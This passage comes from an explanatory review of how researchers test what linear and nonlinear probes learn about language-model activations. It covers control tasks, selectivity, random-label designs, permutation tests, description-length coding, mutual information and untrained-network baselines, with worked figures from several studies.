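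**Dropout and early stopping.** Dropout, which sets a random share of a probe's inputs and hidden units to zero at each training step, was then the most popular way to restrain probes. At a rate of 0.4, it raised the selectivity of the linear probe by 3.8 points and of the bilinear probe by 10.1, but slightly lowered the selectivity of both part-of-speech perceptrons. At a rate of 0.6, it helped the dependency perceptron with two hidden layers but not the one with a single layer. Stopping training early made the dependency perceptrons more selective but made little difference to part-of-speech tagging.

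The mixed results for dropout are less surprising given that experimenters usually use regularization to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy. Memorizing a label for each word does not create such a gap in a control task, because the word keeps the same label in new sentences. A setting that minimizes the gap may therefore not reduce this memorization.

Researchers disagree about whether experimenters should aim for high selectivity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) interprets Hewitt and Liang's proposal as advice to tune a probe's settings to maximize selectivity, but measures description length instead. Pimentel and colleagues object that such tuning favors probes that are bad at memorizing, even though memorizing words is part of knowing a language. They want to estimate the mutual information between activations and labels, and the most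 accurate probe gives the best estimate, however complex it is.

The two sides also disagree about the errors that flexible probes make. Hewitt and Liang trained ten linear probes and ten perceptrons and inspected their mistakes by hand. The perceptrons were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", but they often labeled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun when the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the perceptrons combined two separate cues, the plural ending and the signs of a proper noun, into a distinction that ELMo does not make. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the perceptron is more accurate overall, so a weaker probe increases the risk of misreading the network.

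This reply is weak for part-of-speech tagging, where the overall accuracies are 97.3% and 97.2%. It is more persuasive for dependency edges, where the perceptron's advantage is larger. But total accuracy doesn't show whether the network or the probe made the distinction, which is Hewitt and Liang's concern.

### When layers change places

Earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison with control tasks. They added a baseline that feeds ELMo's word embeddings, which ignore context, through untrained recurrent layers. For the linear probe, the results were as follows, with control accuracy calculated as real accuracy minus selectivity:

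| Activations | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained recurrent layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Accuracy was 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity was 5.4 points higher on the second. The perceptron showed the same reversal, with selectivity rising from 4.5 on the first layer to 8.8 on the second. The pattern was less consistent for dependency edges, where the perceptron was again more selective on the second layer but the bilinear probe was slightly less so, at 6.2 compared with 6.7 on the first.

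Hewitt and Liang propose that probes use word identity to predict part of speech. Word identity may be easier to decode from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and this alone could explain the first layer's higher part-of-speech accuracy. The lower control accuracy in the second layer fits this explanation, but it does not show that the first-layer probe relied on word identity when predicting real tags. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, Hewitt concedes that the result "merely reopens the question".

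With the linear probe, accuracy on the second layer is barely higher than on the untrained baseline, and with the perceptron it is slightly lower, at 97.0% compared with 97.1%. But the linear probe's control accuracy is 10.5 points lower on the second layer, which indicates that word identity is harder to read there. Since the probe reaches about the same accuracy on the real task despite this, it probably uses something the network learned in training.

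### Two causes of a high control score

Control accuracy ranges from 65.2% to 75.7% across the three rows of the table. All three rows use the same type of probe and the same control task, so the difference must come from the activations. To predict control labels, a probe needs enough capacity to store an arbitrary label for each word, and activations from which it can read the word's identity. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the network.

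Two networks can encode part of speech equally clearly, yet probes trained on them can differ widely in selectivity. Suppose the activations of the first network have one coordinate for each part of speech and contain nothing else. Even a probe of unlimited capacity could not distinguish "cat" from "dog", so it would do badly on the control task and have high selectivity. If the second network has the same coordinates and also one for each word type, a linear probe could read every part of speech perfectly, but it could also reach the ceiling on the control task, so its selectivity would be close to zero.

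Li and colleagues showed that control accuracy in GPT-2 depends partly on the network. When they reset all of the network's weights at random, the control accuracy of a logistic regression probe fell from 48.75% to 35.76%, and that of a perceptron fell from 69.58% to 45.71%. They reasoned that control accuracy would have stayed the same if it measured only the probe.

They also tested an alternative to probing, in which they trained a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that leads GPT-2 to output the tag itself. With the trained network, this method was the most accurate of the three on the real task, at 94.28%. With the random network, it hardly beat guessing the most common tag, so by that comparison it learned the least on its own. Yet its control accuracy with the trained network was 74.48%, so it had the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the perceptron and 40.8 for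 logistic regression. Choosing a method by selectivity would therefore have favored logistic regression, the least accurate of the three.

Experimenters can't tell from a single selectivity score which of the two causes produced it, but they can partly separate the causes by varying either the probe or the layer and keeping the other fixed. If they train two different probes on the same activations, a difference in control accuracy reflects the probes. If they train one type of probe, with the same settings, on two layers, the difference reflects how easily that type of probe can recover word identity from each layer.

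### Negative selectivity in Pythia

*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a probe's selectivity depends on the property being probed. Wang and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream of two open Pythia language models, with 410 million and 1 billion parameters. They used 19 published checkpoints of each model, from the first training step to the last, and measured selectivity for 12 properties at every layer.

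Four of the properties were syntactic. Selectivity was negative at every checkpoint, in both models, for two of these:

- dependency length, which is the distance and direction from a word to its parent, sorted into nine classes, and
- dependency depth, which is the number of steps from a word to the root of the tree, sorted into 12 classes.

The other two syntactic properties, part of speech and dependency relation type, did not show this pattern. Wang and colleagues explain the negative values by the fact that a control label depends only on the word, whose identity a linear probe can easily read from the residual stream, whereas dependency length and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence.

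The models still learned about these properties despite the negative selectivity, which rose steadily during training in both cases but never reached zero. Control accuracy changed much less than real accuracy, so for many properties, including part of speech, the selectivity curve was almost the real accuracy curve shifted downward. Subtracting the control score therefore added little information about when a model acquires a property. Wang and colleagues mainly aimed to compare the timing of the steepest rise in selectivity with the timing of a signal in the training gradients. When they used the raw probe score instead of selectivity, the order of the two events changed for only one of the 12 properties in each model.

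The nearly constant control scores seem hard to reconcile with the drop that Li and colleagues found in a randomly reset GPT-2, because a Pythia model after one training step is also practically untrained. Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. Li and colleagues' logistic regression probe read only the last layer and passed through the training data once, while Wang and colleagues probed every layer and made ten passes. A probe trained for longer may learn to recognize words even from an untrained network.

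Five other properties were statistics of tokens and short token sequences, such as the probability of a token given the previous one. For these, the control task failed in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues scored the probes' numerical predictions by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. No sequence appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could not reuse memorized control labels. All the control scores were negative. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control score, so it was higher than the real probe's score, and for some of these properties it exceeded 1.

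### Estimating what memorization contributes

Control accuracy can overestimate the real-task accuracy that a probe could obtain by memorizing words, as the negative selectivity values for dependency depth show. Suppose the word "bill" occurs three times, at depths 2, 3 and 5. A probe that memorizes a single depth for the word is right at most once, but a probe that memorizes its control label is right all three times. Pimentel and colleagues criticize control tasks for removing ambiguity in this way. In part-of-speech tagging, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but its control label is always the same. The distortion is fairly small for part-of-speech tagging, because most words are not very ambiguous, but it is large for dependency depth, where subtracting control accuracy overcorrects.

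A more direct estimate comes from a lookup table that gives each word its most frequent real label. Wang and colleagues used this kind of baseline in a separate experiment on the 410-million-parameter model. Their probe used the activation just before a verb to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. In each sentence, at least one noun between the subject and the verb differed from the subject in number, so the word nearest the verb could be misleading.

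Always predicting the more common answer gave 66.9% accuracy. A lookup table that used only the last word before the verb reached 84.7%, and the probe rose to 93% after about 1,000 steps of the model's training. Memorizing the usual answer for each last word could therefore explain most of the probe's accuracy, but the remaining eight points or so required information from earlier in the sentence.

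## What different kinds of random labels test

In Hewitt and Liang's control task, each word type gets one random label, so a probe can learn the label in training and reuse it on new sentences. Later papers use "control task" and "random labels" for several other procedures. Barez and colleagues describe a control task as one that "assigns random labels to inputs", and Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, mention control tasks with "randomly sampled labels". Either phrase could also describe giving each example its own random label. The difference matters because a probe of any size is then expected to score at chance on held-out data.

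### Why independent labels give chance accuracy

Suppose an experimenter draws a label for each example, independently of its activation and of all other labels, then trains a probe on some of the examples and tests it on the rest. The probe's prediction for a test example can depend on that example's activation and on everything in the training set. None of this carries information about the test label, so the prediction and the label are independent. If the probe predicts label k with probability qₖ and the experimenter draws it with probability pₖ, then

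P(correct) = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + … + q_K p_K

When all K labels are equally likely, every pₖ is 1/K. The qₖ add up to 1, so the sum is 1/K, whatever the probe predicts. Expected held-out accuracy is therefore 50% for two labels and 33.3% for three. The argument doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, the penalty or the training procedure, so it holds for a heavily penalized linear probe and for a neural network with a billion weights.

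If some labels are more common than others, a probe does best by guessing the most common one every time. Individual results vary around the expected accuracy a with a standard deviation of √(a(1−a)/n) for n test examples, which is about 3.5 percentage points for 200 examples labeled by coin toss.

Training accuracy can therefore show that a probe lacks the capacity to memorize independent labels, but chance accuracy on held-out data can't. A linear probe with 4,097 weights, fitted by least squares, accounts for a share r = 4,097/N of the variation in N random labels. As long as no small set of sentences dominates the fit, its training accuracy is roughly Φ(√(r/(1−r))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about 80% for 10,000 sentences and 58% for 100,000. With 1,000 sentences, fewer than it has weights, the probe fits every label. Held-out accuracy is 50% in all three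 cases.

Barez and colleagues warn that a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, even when the activations contain no information about the property. This is true of training accuracy, but high accuracy on held-out examples would then be luck. They themselves suggest that a limited test set is the likely cause when a nonlinear probe appears to construct a property from noise.

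If a probe reliably beats chance on independent labels, something in the experiment has broken the independence. For example, a tenth of the test examples may also be in the training set with the same labels. A probe that memorizes them would get 55% of coin tosses right. The experimenter may also have used the test labels to choose a layer. With 200 test examples, the best of 32 layers would reach about 57% on average if their scores varied independently, and somewhat less in practice because neighboring layers have similar activations. Random labels reveal duplicated examples only if the copies share a label, as they do when the experimenter assigns labels before making the copies. If each copy gets its own coin toss, accuracy stays at chance.

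Hewitt and Liang's control task deliberately breaks the independence between training and test labels by giving each word type one fixed label, but this affects only types that occur in both sets.

### Five ways to randomize labels

The table compares five designs by their held-out scores. It assumes a sound split between training and test data, except where a high score would reveal a fault in the split.

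| Design | What stays the same | What a probe could exploit | Meaning of a high score | Meaning of a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent label for each example | Expected label frequencies | Unequal label frequencies | Test labels have leaked into training or selection | Expected of every probe, so no evidence about capacity |
| Labels permuted across examples | Exact label counts | Unequal label frequencies | Test labels have leaked into training or selection | Expected of every probe, so no evidence about capacity |
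| One label fixed per type | The label of all examples of a type | The identity of types seen in training | The probe can recognize types and memorize their labels | The probe can't recognize or memorize the types, or they don't recur in the test data |
| Labels permuted within a group, such as a position in a text | Label counts in each group | Differences in label frequency between groups | Group membership predicts the labels well | The groups have similar label frequencies, or the probe can't tell the groups apart |
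| Whole label sequences permuted | The order of labels in a sequence, and label frequencies at each position | Position in the sequence | Position predicts the labels well | Position is a poor guide to the labels, or the probe can't read it |

Permuting labels across examples differs slightly from drawing them independently, because permuting keeps the number of each label fixed. Suppose 100 examples have 50 labels of each kind, and the experimenter holds out one example at a time. The training set then always has 49 labels of the held-out kind and 50 of the other, so a probe that guesses the more common training label is always wrong. This effect is negligible with an ordinary split of a few thousand examples.

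### Random labels that cannot carry over

Huq, Child and colleagues (2026) permuted labels across examples in *Knowing Before Answering*, a study of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with a question. Their linear probes used the activation at the last prompt token to predict whether five documents contained one answer to the question, no answer or two conflicting answers. They made three examples from each of 2,391 questions, one per label, and split the questions 70/10/20 into training, validation and test sets.

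Huq and colleagues report the shuffled-label control for 13 models, whose probes had accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91 on the real labels. With shuffled labels, average accuracy fell to 0.332, with a standard deviation of 0.013. They conclude that the probes depend on meaningful labels "rather than the classifier simply separating arbitrary classes".

The control supports a narrower conclusion, that no labels leaked between the training and test sets. With three equally common labels and 1,435 test examples, we can predict an accuracy of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.012 without training a probe. Because the activations have 5,120 dimensions and the training set has about 5,020 examples, a linear probe could fit arbitrary training labels perfectly and still score 0.33 on the test set.

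Other parts of the experiment give better evidence of what the probes learned. Every question occurs with all three labels, so recognizing the question doesn't help. A classifier that saw only word frequencies in the question and documents reached just 0.356. A probe might still detect near-duplicate text instead of the contradiction, because Huq and colleagues built each conflicting example from a document and a copy of it with a different answer. Shuffling the labels can't test for this, but adding examples in which both copies agree would.

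Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, gave each question one fixed random answer, a design that looks like Hewitt and Liang's. They trained five versions of a vision-language model to produce latent tokens, which are continuous vectors that come between the image and the answer. They probed each version on 191 multiple-choice questions about finding details in cluttered images. Linear probes predicted the answer letter, from A to D, from either the activation the model uses to produce its answer or the latent vector it feeds back into itself.

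The control task used by Zhang and colleagues could not measure memorization. Each question gives a probe only one activation, and they used five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four-fifths of the questions and tests it on the rest. The control label of a training question therefore never applies to a test question. Expected control accuracy is 25% for any probe, even though these probes had 2,048 inputs and only about 153 training questions and so could have fitted almost any assignment of letters. Zhang and colleagues write that a probe can beat chance on the control task only through its own capacity, but with this split, capacity does not raise expected accuracy either. To measure memorization, they would have needed several images or wordings of each question, with the same random letter in training and test.

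They report a selectivity above 25 points at the answer position for all five versions, and take this as evidence that the decodability is not an artifact of the type of probe. Unequal label frequencies inflate these figures. The real answers were A for 71 questions, B for 70, C for 27 and D for 23, so always guessing A gives 37.2% accuracy. The control letters were equally likely, so the same guess gives about 25% on the control task. A probe that only learned to guess A would therefore have a selectivity of about 12 points.

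Comparing the probes with 37.2% still supports the main finding. At the answer position, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 69.1%. At the latent vector, four versions scored below 37.2% and the fifth reached 41.9%, which fits Zhang and colleagues' view that the latent vector carries little information about the answer. They report selectivity below 10 points there for every version, so control accuracy for the version at 41.9% must have been above 31.9%, more than two standard deviations above chance. A single draw of labels can produce such a score by luck, so averaging over many draws would have made the estimate more reliable.

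### Controls that keep the effect of position

A random label can carry over to new questions if it is assigned to something the questions share, such as a position in the text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* applied this idea to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers had each model write out its reasoning, then copied the activation at each token into a run where the model had to answer directly. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the model then answered correctly and "failed" otherwise, and trained linear probes to predict the label.

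Averaged over 25 tasks, only 17% of the activations in Llama and 28% in Qwen were recovering, so always guessing "failed" would have given high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) instead of accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen recovering activation higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1.

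Earlier positions in the reasoning recover more often than later ones, so a probe could do well merely by estimating how far along the model is. The researchers ran two controls for this:

- The **origin control** draws one random label for each position and gives it to every activation there, whatever the question. The labels keep the task's overall share of recovering activations.
- The **within-position control** shuffles the real labels among the activations at the same position, so each position keeps its real success rate.

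| AUROC, averaged over 25 tasks | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real labels | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Origin control | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Within-position control | 0.552 | 0.532 |
| Selectivity, origin | 0.221 | 0.197 |
| Selectivity, within-position | 0.284 | 0.263 |

The researchers divided the data into five folds by question, so no probe trained on activations from its test questions. Most positions still occurred in both the training and test sets, so the origin control is a control task with positions as the types. Its scores above 0.5 show that a linear probe can partly recover the position. The reasoning had at most 400 tokens, few enough that, by Cover's theorem, a hyperplane in thousands of dimensions could separate any labeling of the position averages. The modest scores therefore suggest that activations from different positions overlap heavily.

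The within-position control is more relevant to the researchers' worry. A probe can exploit a declining success rate with only a rough estimate of position, but it needs the exact position to predict origin labels, because they change at random from one token to the next. The within-position control preserves the decline, and its scores of 0.552 and 0.532 show that the probes gain little from it. The researchers interpret the remaining selectivity as evidence that the probes separate recovering from failed activations at the same position. This selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but only 0.042 for Qwen on a causal judgement task, where the real AUROC was 0.524.

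However, activations at the same position come from different questions, and some questions may have many more recovering activations than others. A probe could exploit this by recognizing signs of an easy question. Splitting the data by question prevents the probe from memorizing particular questions, but not from learning what easy ones have in common. Shuffling labels within each question would preserve its success rate and show how much differences in success rate contribute to the probe's score. The control probes also used the penalty chosen for the real labels, so a better-suited penalty might have raised their scores somewhat.

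The researchers also tested probes on tasks they weren't trained on. They left the origin control out of these tests because each task has its own random position labels, so nothing learned from one set applies to another. The within-position control was still meaningful, since success rates might decline similarly across tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.518 for Llama and 0.507 for Qwen, compared with 0.663 and 0.630 for the real probes.

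In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) permuted whole sequences of labels. Jiang trained small models to track a running quantity, such as whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones so far, how many brackets are currently open, or the combined result of a series of rearrangements of three objects. Every position has a label, and the labels of one input form a trajectory. For the control, Jiang reassigned complete trajectories to other inputs, using ten permutations across three training runs of the models. Jiang assigned 80% of the sequences to training and 20% to test before separating them into positions.

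A reassigned trajectory changes from step to step just as a real one does, but it is unrelated to its new input. Position is the only remaining clue, so Jiang compared control accuracy with the accuracy obtainable from position alone.

| Task | Number of labels | Position alone | Mean control accuracy | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 2 | 50.0% | 49.8–50.2% | 99.97–100% |
| Open brackets | 11 | 24.2% | 24.2–24.3% | 100% |
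| Rearrangements | 6 | 17.7% | 17.5–17.9% | 93.8% in the transformer, near 100% in the others |

Chance accuracy depends on the task's design. In the bracket task, guessing uniformly among the 11 labels would give 9% accuracy, but a probe that reads only the position can reach 24%. This is because the count changes by exactly one at every bracket, so it must be even after an even number of brackets and small near the start.

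Jiang describes this as a selectivity control and emphasizes that control accuracy stayed at the position baseline in every layer. That match is good evidence that neither position nor leakage explains the near-perfect scores on the real labels. However, the control doesn't measure the probe's capacity. The test sequences are new and their reassigned trajectories are unrelated to anything in training, so even a far larger probe would probably do no better.

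### How many repetitions a significance claim needs

Repeated shuffling can also show how likely a probe would be to reach its score by luck. This is a permutation test:

1. Train and test the probe on the real labels and record its score.
2. Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, including any choice of layer or penalty.
3. Do this N times, and count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels. Call this number n.
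4. Calculate p = (n + 1)/(N + 1).

The added ones count the real labeling as one of the possible arrangements. If the labels have nothing to do with the activations, the real score is equally likely to take any rank among the N + 1 scores. Jiang applies Phipson and Smyth's formula to random directions instead of shuffled labels, to test whether removing a probe's direction from the activations does more damage than removing a random one.

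With N shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(N + 1), so a claim at the 0.05 level needs at least 19 shuffles, one at 0.01 needs 99 and one at 0.001 needs 999. Jiang's 500 random directions allow a p-value as low as about 0.002. Ten shuffles can't give a p-value below 0.091, however large the difference. This limit hardly matters when the control scores are all near 50% and the real score is near 100%, but it matters when the gap is only a few points.

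More shuffles also make the p-value more precise. If the true value is 0.04, an estimate from 99 shuffles has a standard error of 0.02 and could easily be above 0.05. With 999 shuffles, the standard error is 0.006.

Testing many probes requires even more shuffles. For 50 probes, as in the study of reasoning, the simplest correction divides the 0.05 threshold by 50, giving 0.001, and a p-value that low takes at least 999 shuffles per probe. Jiang used the Holm procedure, which multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. All eight of Jiang's main comparisons had corrected p-values of at most 0.02.

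The test is valid only if every shuffled arrangement would be as likely as the real one when labels and activations are unrelated. Labels of neighboring tokens often violate this condition. A typical reasoning task had 250 questions and about 185 activations per question in Llama, or about 46,000 in total, but activations from the same question are strongly correlated. Shuffling labels one at a time treats all 46,000 as independent, so the shuffled scores cluster too closely around chance and a coincidental pattern in the 250 questions can look significant. Moving whole label sequences between inputs, as Jiang did, preserves the correlation, but this is harder when the reasoning varies in length.

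A small p-value from shuffling individual examples shows only that the labels and activations are related. A tense probe that had memorized verb forms would pass this test easily. A stricter test draws many random labelings of the verb forms, keeps each one fixed across sentences, and checks how often a random labeling is as easy to decode as tense. The number of verb forms or conditions being relabeled then limits how small the p-value can be. Eight conditions have only 35 balanced dichotomies, including the real one, so p cannot fall below 1/35, or about 0.029, even if the real dichotomy is the easiest to decode. Four conditions have only three, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.33, no matter how many sentences the experimenter collects.

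## Description length, information and untrained models as alternatives

Besides control tasks, researchers have proposed other ways to discount what a probe learns by itself. One measures how much data the probe needs before it predicts well. Others keep the real labels but give the probe a poorer input, such as the word without its sentence or the activations of an untrained network.

### Paying for labels in bits

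Voita and Titov, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, treat probing as a communication problem. Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and correct but large when it is confident and wrong. Without a probe, Alice can use the uniform code, which takes log₂ K bits per label for K possible labels.

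Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the cost of conveying it has to count too. In the online code, Alice never sends the probe, because Bob can train an identical one from the labels he has already received:

1. Alice sends the first t₁ labels with the uniform code.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe, from the same random seed, on those examples.
3. Alice uses the probe to encode the next portion of labels.
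4. Both retrain on everything sent so far, and they continue until the labels run out.

With S portions, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − [log₂ p₁(portion 2) + log₂ p₂(portion 3) + … + log₂ p₍S−1₎(portion S)]

where pᵢ is the probability that a probe trained on the first i portions gives to the correct labels of the next one. Voita and Titov started with 0.1% of the dataset and roughly doubled the amount sent at each step.

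For example, 800 sentences could be labeled by tense and, separately, by one coin toss per verb form. Encoding the labels with a well-calibrated probe of accuracy a takes an average of −a log₂ a − (1−a) log₂(1−a) bits per label, which is 1 bit at 50% accuracy and 0.29 bits at 95%.

| Sentences sent | Probe trained on | Accuracy, tense | Bits, tense | Accuracy, coin toss per form | Bits, coin toss per form |
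|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | nothing | 50% | 100 | 50% | 100 |
| 101–200 | first 100 | 90% | 47 | 60% | 97 |
| 201–400 | first 200 | 95% | 57 | 75% | 162 |
| 401–800 | first 400 | 95% | 115 | 95% | 115 |
| Total | | | 319 | | 474 |

In the last portion, the probe is equally accurate on both tasks, so its selectivity is zero. The codelengths still differ by 155 bits because the probe needed fewer examples to learn tense. If the coin were tossed for every sentence instead, no probe could have an expected codelength below the uniform code's 800 bits. A probe that fits its training labels perfectly could have a much longer codelength, since predictions made with 95% confidence but right only half the time take 2.2 bits each on average.

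Voita and Titov tested the method on Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech task, using ELMo and a perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Codelengths are in kilobits.

| Activations | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Codelength, real | Codelength, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

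On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took 1.7 times as many bits to encode. The random tags had the longer codelength in all ten probe settings that Voita and Titov tried, even though accuracy was higher on them in eight. Codelength also ranked the layers more reliably. Changing the random seed could reverse the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy, but not by codelength.

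Part of the gap between real and control codelengths is built into the control task. A probe can't predict a word's random tag before seeing a labeled example of that word, so each new word type adds several bits to the code whatever the activations contain. With 40,000 types at four bits each, that would add 160 kilobits. A longer code for the control task therefore doesn't prove that the network organizes words by grammar, although the differences between layers are still informative.

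The control labels also compressed well compared with the uniform code, which would have taken about 5,100 kilobits. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which applies the online code to a time-series model, says a selective probe should gain nothing over the uniform code on control labels. ELMo's figures suggest that this standard is too strict for tasks where the same types recur.

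### What the extra bits measure

If Alice and Bob had the final probe from the start, they would need bits only to correct its remaining errors. At 95% accuracy on all 800 sentences, that would take 229 bits. Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the online code as the number of bits needed to describe the probe, which is 90 for tense and 245 for the verb-form labels.

They checked this interpretation with a second method, the variational code, which counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights directly. It treats each weight as uncertain and uses fewer bits for weights that need less precision, so training also removes units the probe doesn't need. Each hidden layer began with 1,000 units and ended with 33 to 75 for real tags and 137 to 481 for random ones. The codelengths followed the same pattern as those of the online code.

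*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) gives the interpretation a firmer basis by proving that the excess length of an online code can bound the description length of a network's parameters from above. The bound measures that description length relative to the distribution of parameters that the training algorithm tends to produce. A probe with many weights can therefore have a short description if its training procedure favors that kind of solution. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise notes that the online code depends on the learning algorithm and has no explicit penalty for complexity. Experimenters should therefore keep the training procedure fixed when they compare codelengths.

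Researchers still apply the online code to language models. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) uses it to study gender, and *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) divides the uniform code by the codelength to compare phonological features across languages.

### The case for the best possible probe

The preference of Pimentel and colleagues for the most accurate probe follows from the definition of mutual information,

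I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

which is the number of bits by which the activation R reduces uncertainty about the label T. A probe's average cost per label is H(T | R) plus a penalty for the difference between its probabilities and the true ones. The penalty, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is never negative. Every probe therefore underestimates the mutual information, apart from sampling error, and the one with the lowest loss underestimates it least.

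Activations can't contain more information about a label than the sentence that produced them, a rule known as the data-processing inequality. If every sentence produces different activations, they contain just as much, because someone could in principle recover the sentence from them. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe would therefore reveal something about the language but nothing about the network, so they urge researchers to define formally how easily a probe can extract the information.

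They replace control tasks with control functions, which alter the activations and leave the labels alone. Their control function c identifies the word from its activation and returns a fixed vector for that word, removing the context. The gain is the information lost in this step:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, using the best of 50 perceptrons for each estimate. In English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. It fell to 0.39 bits given a fastText embedding, a fixed vector for each word, and to 0.23 bits given BERT's activation. The gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. For dependency labels, which rely more on context, the gain was 12% in English and smaller in the other ten languages.

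For part of speech, the estimated gain was negative in six of the eleven languages. The true gain can't be negative, because c(R) is computed from R. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. These results weaken the case for ignoring how hard information is to extract, since even heavily tuned probes failed to extract information that R certainly contained.

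Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, draw the opposite conclusion from the data-processing inequality. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the decrypted text, but only the decrypted text is useful to a reader without the key. They therefore measure V-information, which replaces H(T | R) with the lowest average loss that any function in a chosen family V can achieve. If V is the family of linear probes, a layer can contain more V-information about a label than its input does. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) uses V-information to track contextual information through the layers of language models. Unlike the online code, V-information does not account for how many examples a probe needs.

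Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, tried to reconcile control tasks with control functions. They rewrote a probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL

A low loss can come from informative activations or from a probe that has learned the task well, so Hewitt and Liang's distinction has a meaning in information theory. Zhu and Rudzicz showed that if selectivity is measured in bits, its error as an estimate of I(T; R) is the difference between two KL terms, plus a constant. The gain's error has nearly the same form, and with perfect randomization the two errors differ only by terms that don't affect the choice of probe.

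Perfect randomization requires control labels that are unrelated to the activations. Hewitt and Liang's labels do not meet this condition, because each depends on a word that the probe can recognize. The experimental support is also weaker than Zhu and Rudzicz suggest. They ranked over 10,000 probe configurations by both criteria and report that the results "highly agree", but the rank correlations were only 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They consider this high because even the accuracy and loss versions of the same criterion had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. With correlations this low, the two criteria could often select different probes.

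### Untrained networks

Probing an untrained network of the same architecture can show how much of a real property was already easy to read before training. Its layers still mix information from neighboring words, and a probe can learn to use the result. A control task can't show this because its random labels have no real relation to the input.

Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Part-of-speech accuracy was 91.3% on the embeddings, 95.7% on the random first layer and 97.8% on the trained one. Most of the improvement over the embeddings therefore came from mixing them through random weights. Training made more of a difference by codelength, which was 462 kilobits for the embeddings, 294 for the random layer and 192 for the trained layer.

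Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, call information decodable if a probe can extract it and emergent if it comes from the trained transformer weights. They trained four small language models and tested whether linear probes could find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, was 24–26% for untrained transformers and 36–45% for trained ones. The comparison is imperfect because they retrained the word embeddings along with each probe in both conditions, and a trained transformer may make better use of the new embeddings. Without this retraining, probes on individual layers of the trained models scored 10–26%, though they had only 500 training examples.

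Larger models can also give above-chance scores before training. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched individual dimensions for interpretable features and reports average scores of 0.60–0.68 for randomly initialized versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B, compared with 0.76–0.84 for the trained models and 0.50 for chance. The study attributes the untrained models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that remain after random projection.

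*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using untrained networks as a null hypothesis for interpretability research in general. The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics seemed to show a dead fish responding to human emotions. Resetting every weight, resetting a single block and using a partly trained checkpoint test different things. For example, Voita and Titov's baseline keeps ELMo's trained embeddings, so it isolates what the layers above them learned. A complete reset would also remove what the embeddings had learned.

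### Baselines made of words

A probe given only the word measures how well the word predicts the real label. Feng and colleagues tested both this baseline and random labels on Sheared-Llama, a 1.3-billion-parameter language model. One task was to classify telicity, which is whether a verb describes an action with a natural endpoint. A perceptron probe reached 82% accuracy on the real labels and 51% on random ones, a gap of 31 points. When the model processed the verb without its sentence, accuracy was still 75%, so the context accounted for only about seven points.

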